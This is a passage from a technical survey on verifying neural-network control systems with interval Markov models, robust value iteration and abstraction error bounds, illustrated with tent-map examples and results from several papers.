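Noise allows narrower probability intervals than the range from 0 to 1 that a deterministic network often requires. If the next state is Φ(x) + v, where v is a random disturbance, each state x has its own probability of landing in cell j. This probability usually changes gradually as x varies within its own cell, so its smallest and largest values can lie well inside the range from 0 to 1.

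The tent map, for example, sends the cell [0.2, 0.3] to [0.4, 0.6]. Let v have a normal (Gaussian) distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.1, and let the target cell be [0.5, 0.7]. If the network sends a state to m, the next state lands in the target with probability

g(m) = F((0.7 − m)/0.1) − F((0.5 − m)/0.1),

where F(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below t. To bound the transition probability, a program minimises and maximises g over the enclosure. The maximum is at m = 0.6, the centre of the target, where g = F(1) − F(−1) = 0.683. The minimum is at m = 0.4, where g = F(3) − F(1) = 0.157. Every state in the cell therefore lands in the target with a probability between 0.157 and 0.683.

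A looser enclosure widens the probability interval. Extending the enclosure by 0.1 at each end, from [0.4, 0.6] to [0.3, 0.7], removes most of the lower bound, which drops to 0.023 at m = 0.3. The upper bound stays at 0.683 because the smaller enclosure already contained the centre of the target.

The width of the probability interval depends as much on the amount of noise as on the enclosure. With a noise standard deviation of 0.01, the exact reachable set gives an interval of practically [0, 1], as if there were no noise. With a standard deviation of 0.5, it gives [0.146, 0.159]. This interval is narrow, but the noise is so strong that even a perfect model could not predict the next state well.

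### Interval Markov models

For each state and action in an interval Markov model, the lower bounds on the next-state probabilities must sum to at most 1 and the upper bounds to at least 1. Otherwise, no probability distribution would satisfy the bounds. Samari and colleagues call the version without control inputs an interval Markov chain.

*Bounded Parameter Markov Decision Processes* (Givan, Leach and Dean, 1997) introduced these models under that name. One use it proposed was for groups of states that have different transition probabilities but are merged into a single state, as the states in a cell are.

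The adversary from the first section must be able to pick a different distribution each time the state returns to the same cell, because the state may return to a different point in the cell, where the transition probabilities are different.

### Robust value iteration

Robust value iteration computes the probability of success that a strategy can guarantee against the adversary. Take a model with three states: "working", "goal" and "failed". The last two are final. In the working state, an engineer can use controller A or controller B, with these bounds:

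| Next state | Controller A | Controller B |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | 0.3 to 0.7 | 0.4 to 0.5 |
| Working | 0.2 to 0.6 | 0.1 to 0.3 |
| Failed | 0 to 0.2 | 0.2 to 0.4 |

The value of a state is the guaranteed probability of reaching the goal in the remaining steps. With no steps left, it is 1 for the goal and 0 for the other two states. To find the values with one more step, the program needs the adversary's worst distribution for each controller. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2024) gives a simple procedure for finding this distribution. It sorts the next states by value, assigns each one its lower probability bound, and then distributes the remaining probability from the lowest value upwards without exceeding any state's upper bound.

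For controller A, the lower bounds add up to 0.5, which leaves 0.5 to assign. The failed state gets 0.2, which raises it to its upper bound. The working state gets the other 0.3, which raises it to 0.5, and the goal stays at 0.3. For controller B, 0.3 is left to assign. The failed state gets 0.2 and the working state gets 0.1, so the distribution is 0.4 for failed, 0.2 for working and 0.4 for the goal.

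With one step left, A guarantees a probability of 0.3 and B guarantees 0.4, so B is better. With two steps left, the guaranteed probability from the working state after the first step is 0.4. Choosing A first therefore guarantees 0.3 + 0.5 · 0.4 = 0.5, while choosing B first guarantees 0.4 + 0.2 · 0.4 = 0.48, so A is better. A is still better with more steps left, and the guaranteed probability rises to 0.55 with three steps and 0.575 with four, approaching 0.6 as the number of steps grows.

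To find the highest probability, the program sorts the states in the opposite order. Under controller A, the goal then gets probability 0.7, the working state 0.3 and the failed state 0, so the system eventually reaches the goal with probability 1. A system that always uses A therefore succeeds with a probability between 0.6 and 1.

This procedure also suits graphics processors. The software package *IntervalMDP.jl* (2024) sorts the states in parallel, then computes running totals of the gaps between their lower and upper bounds. Each state's share of the remaining probability can then be computed from its running total without waiting for the others.

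If the number of steps is unlimited, the program needs a rule for when to stop. Many programs stop when the values hardly change from one round to the next, but the values can still be far from the answer. *Interval Iteration for Markov Decision Processes* reports a test on a model with 41 states, where the correct probability was 0.5. The model checker PRISM returned about 0.194, and another, MRMC, returned 0. Because the values rise from below, stopping early still gives a valid lower bound on the probability of success, but it can underestimate the probability of failure, so the result may not be a valid upper bound.

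Interval iteration solves this by computing a second sequence that bounds the answer from above. In the example, it starts at 1 for the working state and continues with 0.8, 0.7, 0.65 and 0.625. After four rounds, the answer must lie between 0.575 and 0.625. In general, the program first has to simplify the graph, or the upper sequence may never converge to the answer. The problem doesn't arise for a fixed number of steps, because the program runs exactly that many rounds.

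### From a noisy network to an interval model

In *Formal Control Synthesis for Stochastic Neural Network Dynamic Models*, Adams, Lahijanian and Laurenti construct such a model for networks with Gaussian noise. Each action has its own network and can represent, for example, a different feedback controller. The task is a temporal logic statement about a finite sequence of states, such as "always avoid the obstacle and eventually reach the goal". Their program searches for the strategy with the highest guaranteed probability of completing the task inside a safe region.

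The noise in different coordinates may be correlated, so the program changes to coordinates in which the noise is independent with variance 1, and uses boxes in these coordinates as cells. The probability of landing in a target box is then a product with one factor per coordinate, and each factor has the same form as g.

The program encloses the outputs of a cell by computing a lower and an upper linear bound on the network. At each point of the cell, the two bounds define a box that contains the output. Any point of the cell is a weighted average of the corners, and because the bounds are linear, its box is the same weighted average of the corner boxes. The convex hull of the corner boxes (the smallest convex set that contains them) therefore encloses all the outputs. The program only needs to evaluate the bounds at the corners, of which a cell with n coordinates has 2ⁿ.

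The next step is to minimise and maximise the landing probability over this hull. The logarithm of the probability is concave, so the minimum lies at a corner of the hull and standard convex optimisation can find the maximum. But the program would have to solve both problems for every pair of cells, and 10,000 cells have 100 million pairs.

The faster method puts a box around the hull and treats each coordinate separately. Each factor is largest when the mean is as close as possible to the centre of the target's range, and smallest when it is as far away as possible. This rule gave m = 0.6 and m = 0.4 in the tent map example. The method needs no optimisation, and targets in the same position relative to the box share extreme points.

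The box can loosen the bounds considerably. Suppose the network sends each point (x, y) of the unit square to (x, x), the noise has variance 1, and the target is the square with x between 1 and 2 and y between −1 and 0. The hull is the diagonal from (0, 0) to (1, 1), and the largest landing probability on it is 0.058, at (0.5, 0.5). The box around the diagonal also contains the point (1, 0), where the probability is 0.117, so the upper bound doubles. In their experiments, Adams and colleagues used the box for all bounds except the lower bound for targets that overlap the enclosure, for which they checked the corners of the hull.

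### The probability of leaving the safe region

The model also needs bounds on the probability that the state leaves the safe region S. Let T(S|x) be the probability that the next state is in S when the present state is x. The probability of leaving is 1 − T(S|x), so for every state x in a cell it lies between

1 − max T(S|x) and 1 − min T(S|x),

where the maximum and minimum are over the cell. If S is a box in the new coordinates, the program can bound T(S|x) with the same rule as before by treating S as one large target.

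The paper's printed formula for the probability of leaving S has the region outside S in place of S, so it bounds the probability of staying instead. For example, the tent map sends the cell [0.45, 0.5] to [0.9, 1]. With S = [0, 1] and noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, the next state stays in S with a probability between 0.5 and 0.841, so it leaves with a probability between 0.159 and 0.5. The printed formula would give 0.5 to 0.841 for leaving.

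### Why the bounds hold for the network

After finding a strategy, the program computes the strategy's lowest probability of success from each cell, assuming an adversary that works against the task, and its highest, assuming one that helps. Adams and colleagues' main theorem is that, for every starting state in the cell, the noisy network's true probability of success under this strategy lies between these two numbers.

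For reaching a goal within a given number of steps, the bounds can be proved by induction. With no steps left, the lower bound is correct because every cell lies entirely inside or entirely outside the goal. Suppose the lower bounds are correct with k steps left, and consider a state x with k + 1 steps left. It moves to each cell j with some probability T(j|x), and from there it reaches the goal with probability at least the k-step lower bound for cell j. The probabilities T(j|x) lie within the model's intervals, so the adversary could choose them. Its worst choice therefore gives a lower bound no higher than the true probability of success from x. The proof for the upper bound is the same with the inequalities reversed.

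The proof makes no assumption about where the state is within a cell, so the interval model avoids the Ulam chain's error over several steps. However, it gives a range of probabilities instead of a single one.

### Three experiments

Adams and colleagues tested the method on a laptop. The program started with large cells and split those that contributed most to the uncertainty.

| Task | Coordinates | Actions | Layers × neurons | Final states | Time |
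|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A car passes an obstacle and reaches a goal | 3 | 7 | 4 × 50 | about 10,000 | 36 minutes |
| Visit two regions and avoid an obstacle | 2 | 4 | 3 × 20 | 1,500 | 65 seconds |
| Reach a goal and avoid an obstacle | 5 | 3 | 5 × 100 | about 15,000 | 2 hours |

The paper's table of settings lists the first two systems in the opposite order from the text, so the network sizes here are matched to the systems by number of coordinates.

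For the car, the program labeled a starting cell "yes" if the lower bound on the strategy's probability of success was at least 0.95, "no" if the upper bound was below 0.95, and undecided otherwise. It split cells mostly in critical areas such as the corners of the obstacle. The final model had about a fifth as many states as a uniform grid with cells as small as its smallest.

The result for the system with five coordinates is the most impressive of the three. A uniform grid with 15,000 cells would have fewer than seven divisions per coordinate, yet the program showed that for a large part of the region the strategy either almost always or almost never succeeds. Building the interval models took an hour and a half of the two hours.

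However, the printed settings for this system can't all be right. Three of the coordinates have to stay between −0.4 and 0.4, and the table lists a noise variance of 0.05, or a standard deviation of 0.22. Even if the network sent the state to the exact centre of the range, the probability that all three coordinates stay inside for one step would be about 0.80, so no strategy could succeed almost always from a start outside the goal. The result is plausible if 0.05 is the standard deviation.

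### Faulty actions

Randomness can also come from how actions are executed. *Probabilistic Guarantees for Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Bacci and Parker, 2020) studies controllers whose network picks actions deterministically but whose hardware sometimes executes them incorrectly. In the paper's tests, the hardware executed each action twice with probability 0.2.

The program takes a box of states and splits it into parts on which the network picks the same action. For each part, it encloses the next states after one execution and after two, and gives these enclosures the probabilities 0.8 and 0.2. These probabilities are exact, so the model doesn't need probability intervals. The part of the box that contains the state is unknown, so the model represents it as a choice, which makes the model an ordinary Markov decision process. The program uses the choice with the highest probability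 of failure.

The program makes each enclosure a new state of the model and then encloses that state's outputs, without using a fixed partition. This avoids the error of replacing an enclosure by all the cells it touches, but the model grows with every step. For seven steps, the model had up to 160,000 states for a pendulum with two coordinates and up to 75,000 for a pole on a cart with four coordinates. The computations took about 50 and 30 minutes, respectively. The upper bound on the probability of failure was zero for part of the pendulum's starting region, and splitting the remaining starting boxes revealed more safe areas.

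### Random policies

Some controllers choose their actions at random on purpose, for example so that an opponent cannot predict them. Bacci and Parker (2022), in *Verified Probabilistic Policies for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, extended their method to such policies. The network has one output zⱼ for each action, and the softmax function turns the outputs into probabilities:

pⱼ = exp(zⱼ) / (exp(z₁) + … + exp(zₖ)).

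The probabilities now depend on the state, so the model uses intervals. For each set of states, mixed-integer programs find the exact range of every output zⱼ, and these ranges give bounds on pⱼ. Since pⱼ rises with zⱼ and falls with every other output, the upper bound combines the largest zⱼ with the smallest values of the others, and the lower bound does the opposite.

The printed formula for the upper bound is wrong because, for the other actions, it uses 1 minus the smallest output instead of the smallest output. Suppose there are two actions, with z₁ between 1 and 2 and z₂ between 0 and 1. The correct upper bound on p₁ is exp(2)/(exp(2) + exp(0)) = 0.881. The printed formula gives exp(2)/(exp(2) + exp(1)) = 0.731, which is too low if some state has the outputs 2 and 0.

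Even the correct formula can give loose bounds because it bounds each output separately, which is the dependency problem again. If z₁ and z₂ both equal x, each action always has probability 1/2, but for x between 0 and 1 the formula gives the interval from 0.269 to 0.731. Since the softmax depends only on differences between outputs, a program could bound z₂ − z₁ directly. That difference is 0 here, so both bounds would be 1/2.

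If an interval is too wide, the program splits the set of states until no action's probability varies by more than a chosen threshold. It then builds the model step by step, as in the 2020 method.

### Why only failure has an upper bound

Bacci and Parker prove that the true probability of failure within k steps is never higher than the model's maximum. In the published proof, the adversary chooses the upper bound of every transition at once, but these bounds may add up to more than 1. The theorem still holds, because the adversary can instead choose the probabilities that the policy uses at the true state. These lie within the bounds and add up to 1, so the induction works as before.

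The model's minimum doesn't give a lower bound on the probability of failure, because an abstract state counts as failed if it contains even one failing state. Suppose a system fails when its state exceeds 1. The tent map never exceeds 1, but interval arithmetic encloses the outputs of its middle cell in [0, 4/3], so the model fails with probability 1 even if the adversary tries to prevent it.

For a valid lower bound, the program would have to count an abstract state as failed only if every state in it fails, and then minimise over every choice. Adams and colleagues get both bounds from one model because their cell borders follow the borders of the task's regions, but enclosures used as abstract states usually cross such borders.

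### Rectangles, octagons and merging

The result also depends strongly on the shape of the enclosures and on whether the program merges them. A rectangle limits each coordinate, while an octagon also limits sums and differences of coordinates, so it can follow a diagonal. If a new enclosure lies inside an old one, the program can merge them by using the old one for both. Merging keeps the model smaller but adds states that the system may never reach.

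Bacci and Parker tested both on a ball that a paddle has to keep bouncing and on a car that must not hit the car in front. The table gives results for the ball over 20 steps, using the larger of two starting regions, and for the car over 7 steps, with a threshold of 0.33.

| Task | Shape | Merging | States | Upper bound on failure | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ball | Rectangles | Yes | 7,796 | 0.63 | 30 |
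| Ball | Octagons | Yes | 6,273 | 0 | 33 |
| Ball | Rectangles | No | 23,337 | 0.006 | 91 |
| Ball | Octagons | No | 16,837 | 0 | 111 |
| Car | Rectangles | Yes | 10,702 | 0.084 | 85 |
| Car | Octagons | Yes | 6,394 | 0.078 | 60 |
| Car | Rectangles | No | 24,184 | 0.040 | 176 |
| Car | Octagons | No | 16,899 | 0.031 | 152 |

All four results for the ball are for the same policy. The octagons prove that this policy never fails within 20 steps, so the bound of 0.63 comes entirely from the model's approximation error. Someone who saw only the first row might therefore reject a safe controller. With merging, a few large rectangles absorbed most of the others and eventually overlapped the unsafe region.

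With merged rectangles, lowering the threshold from 0.5 to 0.33 reduced the bound for the car from 0.62 to 0.084, but increased the time from 29 to 85 minutes. More flexible shapes can give worse bounds. Polyhedra with directions chosen to follow the policy's decision boundaries gave a bound of 0.47 with merging, much worse than rectangles at the same threshold. Bacci and Parker suspect that these shapes group large areas together, which then overlap the unsafe region.

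For a pendulum with three possible actions, the bound was 0.057 over six steps. These tests typically used the largest number of steps that the program could handle in three hours, so the results don't show whether the controllers are safe over longer periods.

### Keeping track of where the noise leads

An interval model bounds the probability of each next cell separately, so the adversary can combine probabilities that never occur together. *Beyond Interval MDPs* (Gracia and Lahijanian, 2025) gives an example with six cells in a row. It divides the noise into five pieces, each with probability 1/5, and piece *i* takes the state to cell *i* or *i* + 1.

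These facts give the interval model a lower bound of 0 for every cell, and an upper bound of 1/5 for the two end cells and 2/5 for the others. The adversary can therefore choose the probabilities 1/5, 2/5 and 2/5 for the first three cells and 0 for the rest. But the fifth piece of noise always leads to cell 5 or 6, so these two cells must have a total probability of at least 1/5.

Gracia and Lahijanian instead use a Markov decision process with set-valued transitions. The model moves to each pair of cells with probability 1/5, and the adversary then picks a cell from the pair. To find the guaranteed value, the program takes the lowest value in each pair and averages these values, weighted by the probabilities of the pieces. This calculation doesn't require sorting or linear programming.

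Suppose the six cells have the values 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1. The interval model guarantees only 0.24, while the set-valued model guarantees (0 + 0.2 + 0.4 + 0.6 + 0.8)/5 = 0.4. If the interval model also includes probability bounds for each pair, it guarantees 0.36. Gracia and Lahijanian prove that, for the same cells and pieces of noise, no choice of such additional bounds can give a better guarantee than the set-valued model.

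The models were tested on systems without neural networks. In the table, the gap is the average difference between the upper and lower bounds on the probability of success, and the time is how long it took to solve the model.

| System | States | Gap, intervals | Gap, sets | Minutes, intervals | Minutes, sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle with 2 coordinates | 3,601 | 0.064 | 0.027 | 7.9 | 2.7 |
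| Vehicle with 3 coordinates | 27,001 | 0.497 | 0.260 | 6.8 | 24.4 |
| Temperature in 4 rooms | 20,737 | 0.150 | 0.021 | 1.1 | 6.8 |

For the vehicle with three coordinates, the guaranteed probability, averaged over a random sample of starting cells, rose from 0.479 to 0.707. In simulations, the strategy from the set-valued model succeeded 91 per cent of the time, well above even the higher guarantee. The set-valued model took longer to solve in higher dimensions because each piece of noise can lead to many cells.

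The method only needs an enclosure of the next states for each cell and each piece of noise, so it should also work for networks. But the theorem doesn't show that the method would improve on Adams and colleagues' model, which integrates over the Gaussian noise exactly. In the tent map example with the enclosure [0.4, 0.6], dividing the noise into pieces bounds the probability of reaching the target [0.5, 0.7] between 0 and 0.840, however small the pieces are. The exact integral bounds it between 0.157 and 0.683. Dividing the noise gives wider bounds because the adversary can choose a different point of the cell for each value of the noise, whereas the true state is at one point before the noise acts.

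### One interval per coordinate

The size of the probability table is a separate problem. With κ divisions for each of n coordinates, an interval model needs up to 2κ²ⁿ bounds per action, two for each pair of cells. *Data-Driven Factored Abstractions of Stochastic Systems* (Nazeri, Soudjani and colleagues, 2026) stores the bounds for each coordinate of the next state separately. The probability of reaching a cell is then the product of the probabilities of its coordinate ranges. This takes 2nκⁿ⁺¹ bounds per action. For five coordinates with ten divisions each, the number falls from 20 billion to 10 million.

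The method requires the coordinates of the next state to be independent given the current state and action. Adams and colleagues' change of coordinates achieves this for Gaussian noise, and their box rule already computes one factor per coordinate before multiplying them. Keeping these factors separate would save memory. It could also tighten the guarantees, because the adversary would have to choose a consistent distribution for each coordinate instead of a separate probability for every cell.

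Nazeri and colleagues compared the two kinds of table on five systems, again without neural networks. The factored models needed 2.6 to 23.6 times less memory. For a vehicle with three coordinates, the factored model raised the guaranteed probability of success from 56 to 76 per cent with 5,000 samples per cell and action, and from 86 to 92 per cent with 25,000. For a robot with four coordinates and 810,000 cells, the ordinary table needed about 80 gigabytes and its program ran out of memory, while the factored model needed 3.4 gigabytes and gave a guaranteed probability of success of 87 per cent.

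The bounds in this comparison came from samples of the system's motion. With fewer probabilities to estimate, the same data give tighter bounds, so part of the improvement would disappear for a network with known weights and noise, though the reduction in memory use would remain. But random policies often violate the independence condition, because a single random action can change several coordinates at once. For example, if a controller randomly brakes or accelerates, a car's position and speed after the step are both low or both high, and a product of separate probabilities would also assign probability to combinations that never happen.

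## Where the error comes from and how it grows

A transition graph usually allows transitions that the network cannot make, for three reasons that one cell of the tent map can illustrate. Suppose we divide [0, 1] into ten cells of width 0.1 and the state is 0.61, which the network maps to 0.78.

- **Forgetting:** The graph records only that the state is in [0.6, 0.7], so it must allow for every output from that cell, which is the interval [0.6, 0.8].
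- **Rounding:** This interval touches the cells on either side, so the graph allows the next state to be anywhere from 0.5 to 0.9.
- **Excess:** Interval arithmetic encloses the outputs in [0.4, 1] instead of [0.6, 0.8], so e is 0.2. After rounding, the graph allows everything from 0.3 to 1, and an exit from the region.

### What one edge means

Let every cell be a box with sides of length h, and let c(i) be the centre of cell i. The distance between two points is the largest difference between them in any coordinate (the maximum norm), and L is the network's Lipschitz constant in this norm.

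If the graph has an edge from i to j, the enclosure for cell i and cell j share some point p. This point is at most h/2 from c(j). It is also at most e from some true output Φ(x), with x in cell i. Since x is at most h/2 from c(i), Φ(x) is at most Lh/2 from Φ(c(i)). Adding the three distances gives

|c(j) − Φ(c(i))| ≤ (1 + L)h/2 + e.

The term Lh/2 comes from forgetting, h/2 from rounding and e from the enclosure. The centres along any path inside the region therefore form a trajectory of a slightly disturbed network, with an added error of at most (1 + L)h/2 + e at each step. For the tent map with h = 0.01 and exact enclosures, this error is at most 0.015.

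If the graph contains a path to a forbidden cell, disturbances of at most 0.015 per step could bring the network to the centre of that cell, even if the path is spurious and the network is safe without disturbances. An engineer who expects disturbances of that size should take the path seriously.

### How the error grows over several steps

Let E(k) be the greatest possible distance between the network's true state after k steps and any point in the cells that the graph can reach in k steps from the same starting cell. At k = 0, both points lie in the same cell, so E(0) ≤ h.

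Now take a point q in a cell j that the graph reaches at step k + 1, coming from cell i. As before, cell j contains a point p within e of some output Φ(x), with x in cell i. The distance from q to p is at most h. The distance from x to the true state is at most E(k), and the network stretches it by at most L. Therefore

E(k+1) ≤ L·E(k) + h + e.

The table gives the resulting bounds for h = 0.01. The last row uses an excess of 2h, which interval arithmetic produces on the right half of the tent map.

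| | Start | 1 step | 2 steps | 3 steps | 4 steps | 5 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L = 1/2, e = 0 | 0.01 | 0.015 | 0.0175 | 0.0188 | 0.0194 | 0.0197 |
| L = 1, e = 0 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.06 |
| L = 2, e = 0 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.15 | 0.31 | 0.63 |
| L = 2, e = 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.13 | 0.29 | 0.61 | 1.25 |

If L is below 1, the error never exceeds the larger of h and (h + e)/(1 − L), however long the path. For L = 1/2 and e = 0, this limit is 0.02. If L is above 1, the bound grows exponentially with the number of steps. In the last row, it exceeds the length of the whole interval after five steps and so gives no information about the error.

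The tent map attains the bound of 0.63 if the graph includes cells that an enclosure only touches. The cell [0, 0.01] maps to [0, 0.02], which touches the next cell, so the graph allows any state in [0, 0.03] after one step. The upper limit rises to 0.07, 0.15, 0.31 and 0.63 over the next four steps, while a state that starts at 0 stays there.

About half of this error comes from the network itself. States that start in [0, 0.01] spread over [0, 0.32] in five steps, so no model given only the starting cell can predict more precisely. Rounding adds the other 0.31. With exact enclosures, halving the cell width gives about one more step of prediction at the same accuracy, but takes 2ᵈ times as many cells for d coordinates.

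### The number of successors

The reachable set of a cell fits in a box with sides of length Lh, and the enclosure extends at most e beyond it on each side. In each coordinate, the enclosure therefore touches at most L + 2e/h + 2 cells, and with d coordinates a cell has at most

(L + 2e/h + 2)ᵈ

successors. For the tent map this is four with exact enclosures and eight with interval arithmetic, counting the outside as one. In six coordinates, the same figures per coordinate would allow 4,096 and 262,144 successors.

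In the formula, the bound on the number of successors stays limited only if e is at most a constant times h, so e must shrink at least as fast as h. If e stays fixed while the cells shrink, e/h grows without limit, and the number of successors may too. The disturbance in the edge bound also never falls below e. If e shrinks like the square root of h, the disturbance goes to zero, but the bound on successors still grows.

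### How fast the enclosures tighten

Interval arithmetic meets this requirement but does no better in general. Each layer multiplies the half-widths by |W|, so the output width is at most a constant times h.

Linear bounds can improve faster as the cells shrink. If the second derivative of a smooth activation such as tanh is at most M in absolute value, the activation stays within Mr²/8 of its chord over a range of length r. Shifting the chord up and down by that amount gives two valid bounds. Since r is at most proportional to the cell width h and the number of neurons is fixed, the total error is at most proportional to h², so halving the cell width divides it by about four.

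A ReLU has no second derivative at its kink. Linear bounds are exact on a cell where every neuron is stable, but an unstable neuron can leave a gap of up to (u − l)/4 between its upper and lower lines, and this gap shrinks only in proportion to the cell width h. On a cell of the tent map centred at 1/2, a lower slope of 0 or 1 leaves an excess of h, while a slope of 1/2 leaves none. For max(x, y) on a square whose diagonal is the line x = y, the excess is h/2 for every slope.

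| Activation on the cell | Interval arithmetic | Linear bounds |
|---|---|---|
| Smooth | order h | order h² |
| ReLU, all neurons stable | order h | 0 |
| ReLU, some neuron unstable | order h | order h in general |

These rates apply to each output coordinate separately. A box around several outputs can still have an excess of order h if the cell's image is slanted. For the network that maps x to (x, x), two corners of the box lie h/2 from the diagonal, and a zonotope avoids this error.

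Kinks cross a smaller share of the cells as the grid gets finer. A straight line passes through at most 2n − 1 cells of an n-by-n grid. The kinks of 20 neurons in one hidden layer therefore cross at most 3,980 cells of a 100-by-100 grid, or 40 per cent, and at most 4 per cent of the cells in a 1,000-by-1,000 grid.

But a single split can make a bound worse. *Optimized Symbolic Interval Propagation for Neural Network Verification* (2022) traces this to rules that set the slope of the lower bound on ReLU from l and u. For example, the network x − 4·relu(x − 1/2) has a maximum of 0.5 on [0.25, 0.6]. The CROWN rule sets the slope to 0, which gives an upper bound of 0.6. After a split in the middle, the rule sets the slope to 1 on the right half, and the bound there rises to 0.725. Keeping the old bound wherever the new one is looser fixes this.

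### One step at a time or several at once

*A Reachability Method for Verifying Dynamical Systems with Deep Neural Network Controllers* (2019) starts with a set of cells, finds every cell reachable from them in one step, and repeats this from the new set, so it rounds at every step.

A program can instead treat k applications of the network as one deeper network and enclose its outputs directly. From the cell [0, 0.01], every neuron is stable for five steps of the tent map, so linear bounds give the exact range, [0, 0.32]. Rounding outward to whole cells once raises the upper end to 0.33, whereas the graph rounds at every step and reaches 0.63.

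Direct enclosure can also show that a system converges. Repeatedly applying the map that sends (x, y) to (x/2 + y, y/2) takes every state towards zero, but the map's Lipschitz constant in the maximum norm is 3/2, so the one-step bound grows without limit. Three steps send (x, y) to (x/8 + 3y/4, y/8), with a Lipschitz constant of 7/8. If each edge represents three steps, the error at the end of an edge never exceeds 8(h + e), where e is now the excess for three steps.

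Bounding several steps at once is harder than bounding one. In *Forward and Backward Reachability Analysis of Closed-loop Recurrent Neural Networks* (2026), the description of the exact set grows in proportion to the total number of unstable ReLUs, which depends on the size of the starting set, the size of the network and the number of steps. To limit this growth, the method replaces exact ReLUs with triangle relaxations, which reintroduce some over-approximation. A graph whose edges each cover five steps also doesn't show where the state was during those steps, so a safety proof needs separate enclosures for the first four.

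### What smaller cells can guarantee

A complete method would find a proof of every true statement. Liu (2018), in *Robust Abstractions for Control Synthesis*, proves something close to completeness for systems with control inputs. Choose any two disturbance sizes δ₁ < δ₂. Some finite model then includes everything the system can do with disturbances up to δ₁ and nothing beyond what it can do with disturbances up to δ₂. It is enough that

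δ₁ + L(h + μ) + h + ε ≤ δ₂,

where μ is the spacing of the grid of control inputs and ε is the permitted excess. For a network map without inputs and with δ₁ = 0, this becomes (1 + L)h + e ≤ δ₂. The term in h is twice as large as in the edge bound because Liu compares all points of the cells, not only their centres.

The theorem requires a closed, bounded region and a Lipschitz map, a condition every ReLU network satisfies. It also requires a small margin at the borders of obstacles and goals. The resulting procedure always ends with either a strategy that works despite disturbances up to δ₁ or a proof that no strategy works for disturbances up to δ₂.

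Without a margin, even tiny cells may not be enough to show that a map stays inside its domain. The tent map never leaves [0, 1], but it reaches 1 at x = 1/2, so any disturbance there could push it out. With lower slopes of 0 or 1, the enclosure for a cell centred at 1/2 extends to 1 + h, so the graph has an edge to the outside state for every h.

Liu leaves efficiency to future work, though the model and the computing time can grow a lot. In the paper's example, a car has to reach a goal without hitting obstacles. With cells of width 0.2 and no disturbance, the model had 12,880 states and 3 million transitions, and the whole computation took 16 seconds. With cells of width 0.05 and a disturbance of 0.05, it had 782,691 states and 1.7 billion transitions, and took 77 minutes. The transitions per state rose from about 235 to 2,207, partly because a fixed disturbance acts like an excess in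 the reachable sets that doesn't shrink with the cells.

Even with the larger model, the condition requires δ₂ to be at least 0.15, because a stationary car stays where it is and so L is at least 1. If the model had contained no strategy, the theorem would have ruled out only strategies that tolerate disturbances three times as large as the one in the design.

Tabbara and colleagues compute bounds on a score that measures how robustly a system reaches its target while avoiding failure, and prove that the error in these bounds shrinks in proportion to the cell width. The theorem assumes a uniform grid, a finite set of actions and a map that keeps every state inside the region. The score discounts later values by a factor γ per step, and the theorem requires γL < 1, where L is the largest factor by which one step can stretch distances. For the tent map, L = 2, so γ would have to be below 1/2,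 and the tenth step would have less than a thousandth of the weight of the start. In their main test, a car at constant speed with γ = 0.96, L is about 1.3, so the condition fails, although the computed bounds are still sound.

*Robust Decidability of Sampled-Data Control of Nonlinear Systems with Temporal Logic Specifications* (Liu, 2019) extends the completeness result to systems that move continuously between control decisions. *Robustly Complete Finite-State Abstractions for Control Synthesis of Stochastic Systems* (Meng and Liu, 2023) extends it to noisy systems, where the perturbation only has to be small on average.

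### Error bounds for noisy systems

For noisy systems there is also an explicit bound on the error in probabilities. The finite model picks one representative state in each cell and uses its transition probabilities for the whole cell. Suppose the probability density of the next state changes by at most H times the change in the present state. Within a cell of size h, the density is then wrong by at most Hh. Over a region of volume V, the probabilities are wrong by at most HhV in one step, and over T steps by at most

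T·h·H·V.

*Automated Verification and Synthesis of Stochastic Hybrid Systems* (2021) states this bound for temporal logic tasks with a finite time limit. The bound does not require stability, but H depends strongly on the noise. For a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, *Quantitative Approximation of the Probability Distribution of a Markov Process* (2015) gives the constant 1/(σ²√(2πe)), where e is Euler's number, not the excess. With a network map, the constant becomes L/(σ²√(2πe)).

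For the tent map with σ = 0.1, H is about 48. To guarantee an error of at most 0.1 over ten steps, the model needs about 4,840 cells. With σ = 0.01, it needs about 484,000, even though the system has only one coordinate. As the noise vanishes, the bound goes to infinity.

For systems whose neighbouring trajectories approach each other, the survey instead bounds the probability that the model and the system ever drift apart by more than a chosen distance. This bound still works when the noise is small, but it doesn't apply to the tent map, which pulls neighbouring trajectories apart. Another remedy is to adapt the grid. The software tool *FAUST²* (2014) can use a separate constant for each part of the region and make cells smaller where the local error is higher.

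### Measuring faithfulness

Theoretical bounds describe the worst case, so it is useful to measure how closely a particular model matches its network. *Computing finite abstractions with robustness margins via local reachable set over-approximation* (Li and Liu, 2015) connects a model's fidelity to how few spurious transitions it has, which can be measured as the share of its edges that are real. When the tent map is divided into thirds, interval arithmetic produces eight edges between cells, of which five are real. For a larger network, a program can run the network from many sampled states and count the distinct edges they use. This gives a lower bound on the share, because an edge that no sample uses may still be real.

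A model with a perfect score can still have spurious paths. For the tent map with cells [0, 0.4) and [0.4, 1], all four edges are real, but nearly two thirds of the ten-cell paths are spurious. A second measure, which covers several steps, is the greatest distance from a point in the predicted cells to the nearest simulated state. For the five steps from [0, 0.01], this distance is about 0.31 with enough simulations. Too few simulations can inflate it, which makes the model look worse than it is.

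The model with a single cell and a self-loop scores perfectly on both measures, because its only edge is real and its predicted set, [0, 1], is exactly what the tent map reaches from that cell. The model is sound, but it rules out no state in [0, 1]. This flaw appears only when we compare the prediction with a single trajectory, because the predicted set then contains points up to a distance of 1 from the true state. A measure of faithfulness should therefore always come with a measure of how much the model rules out.

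For probabilities, the width of the intervals serves this purpose, as in Gracia and Lahijanian's comparison. For yes-or-no questions, we can use the share of the state space that the model decides. Tabbara and colleagues report this share for systems without neural networks:

| System | Coordinates | Share decided | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oscillator | 2 | 97.7% | 5 minutes |
| Aircraft evading a pursuer | 3 | 88.0% | 22 minutes |
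| Vehicle steered by acceleration | 4 | 94.3% | 32 minutes |
| Bicycle model of a car | 5 | 11.5% | 1 minute |

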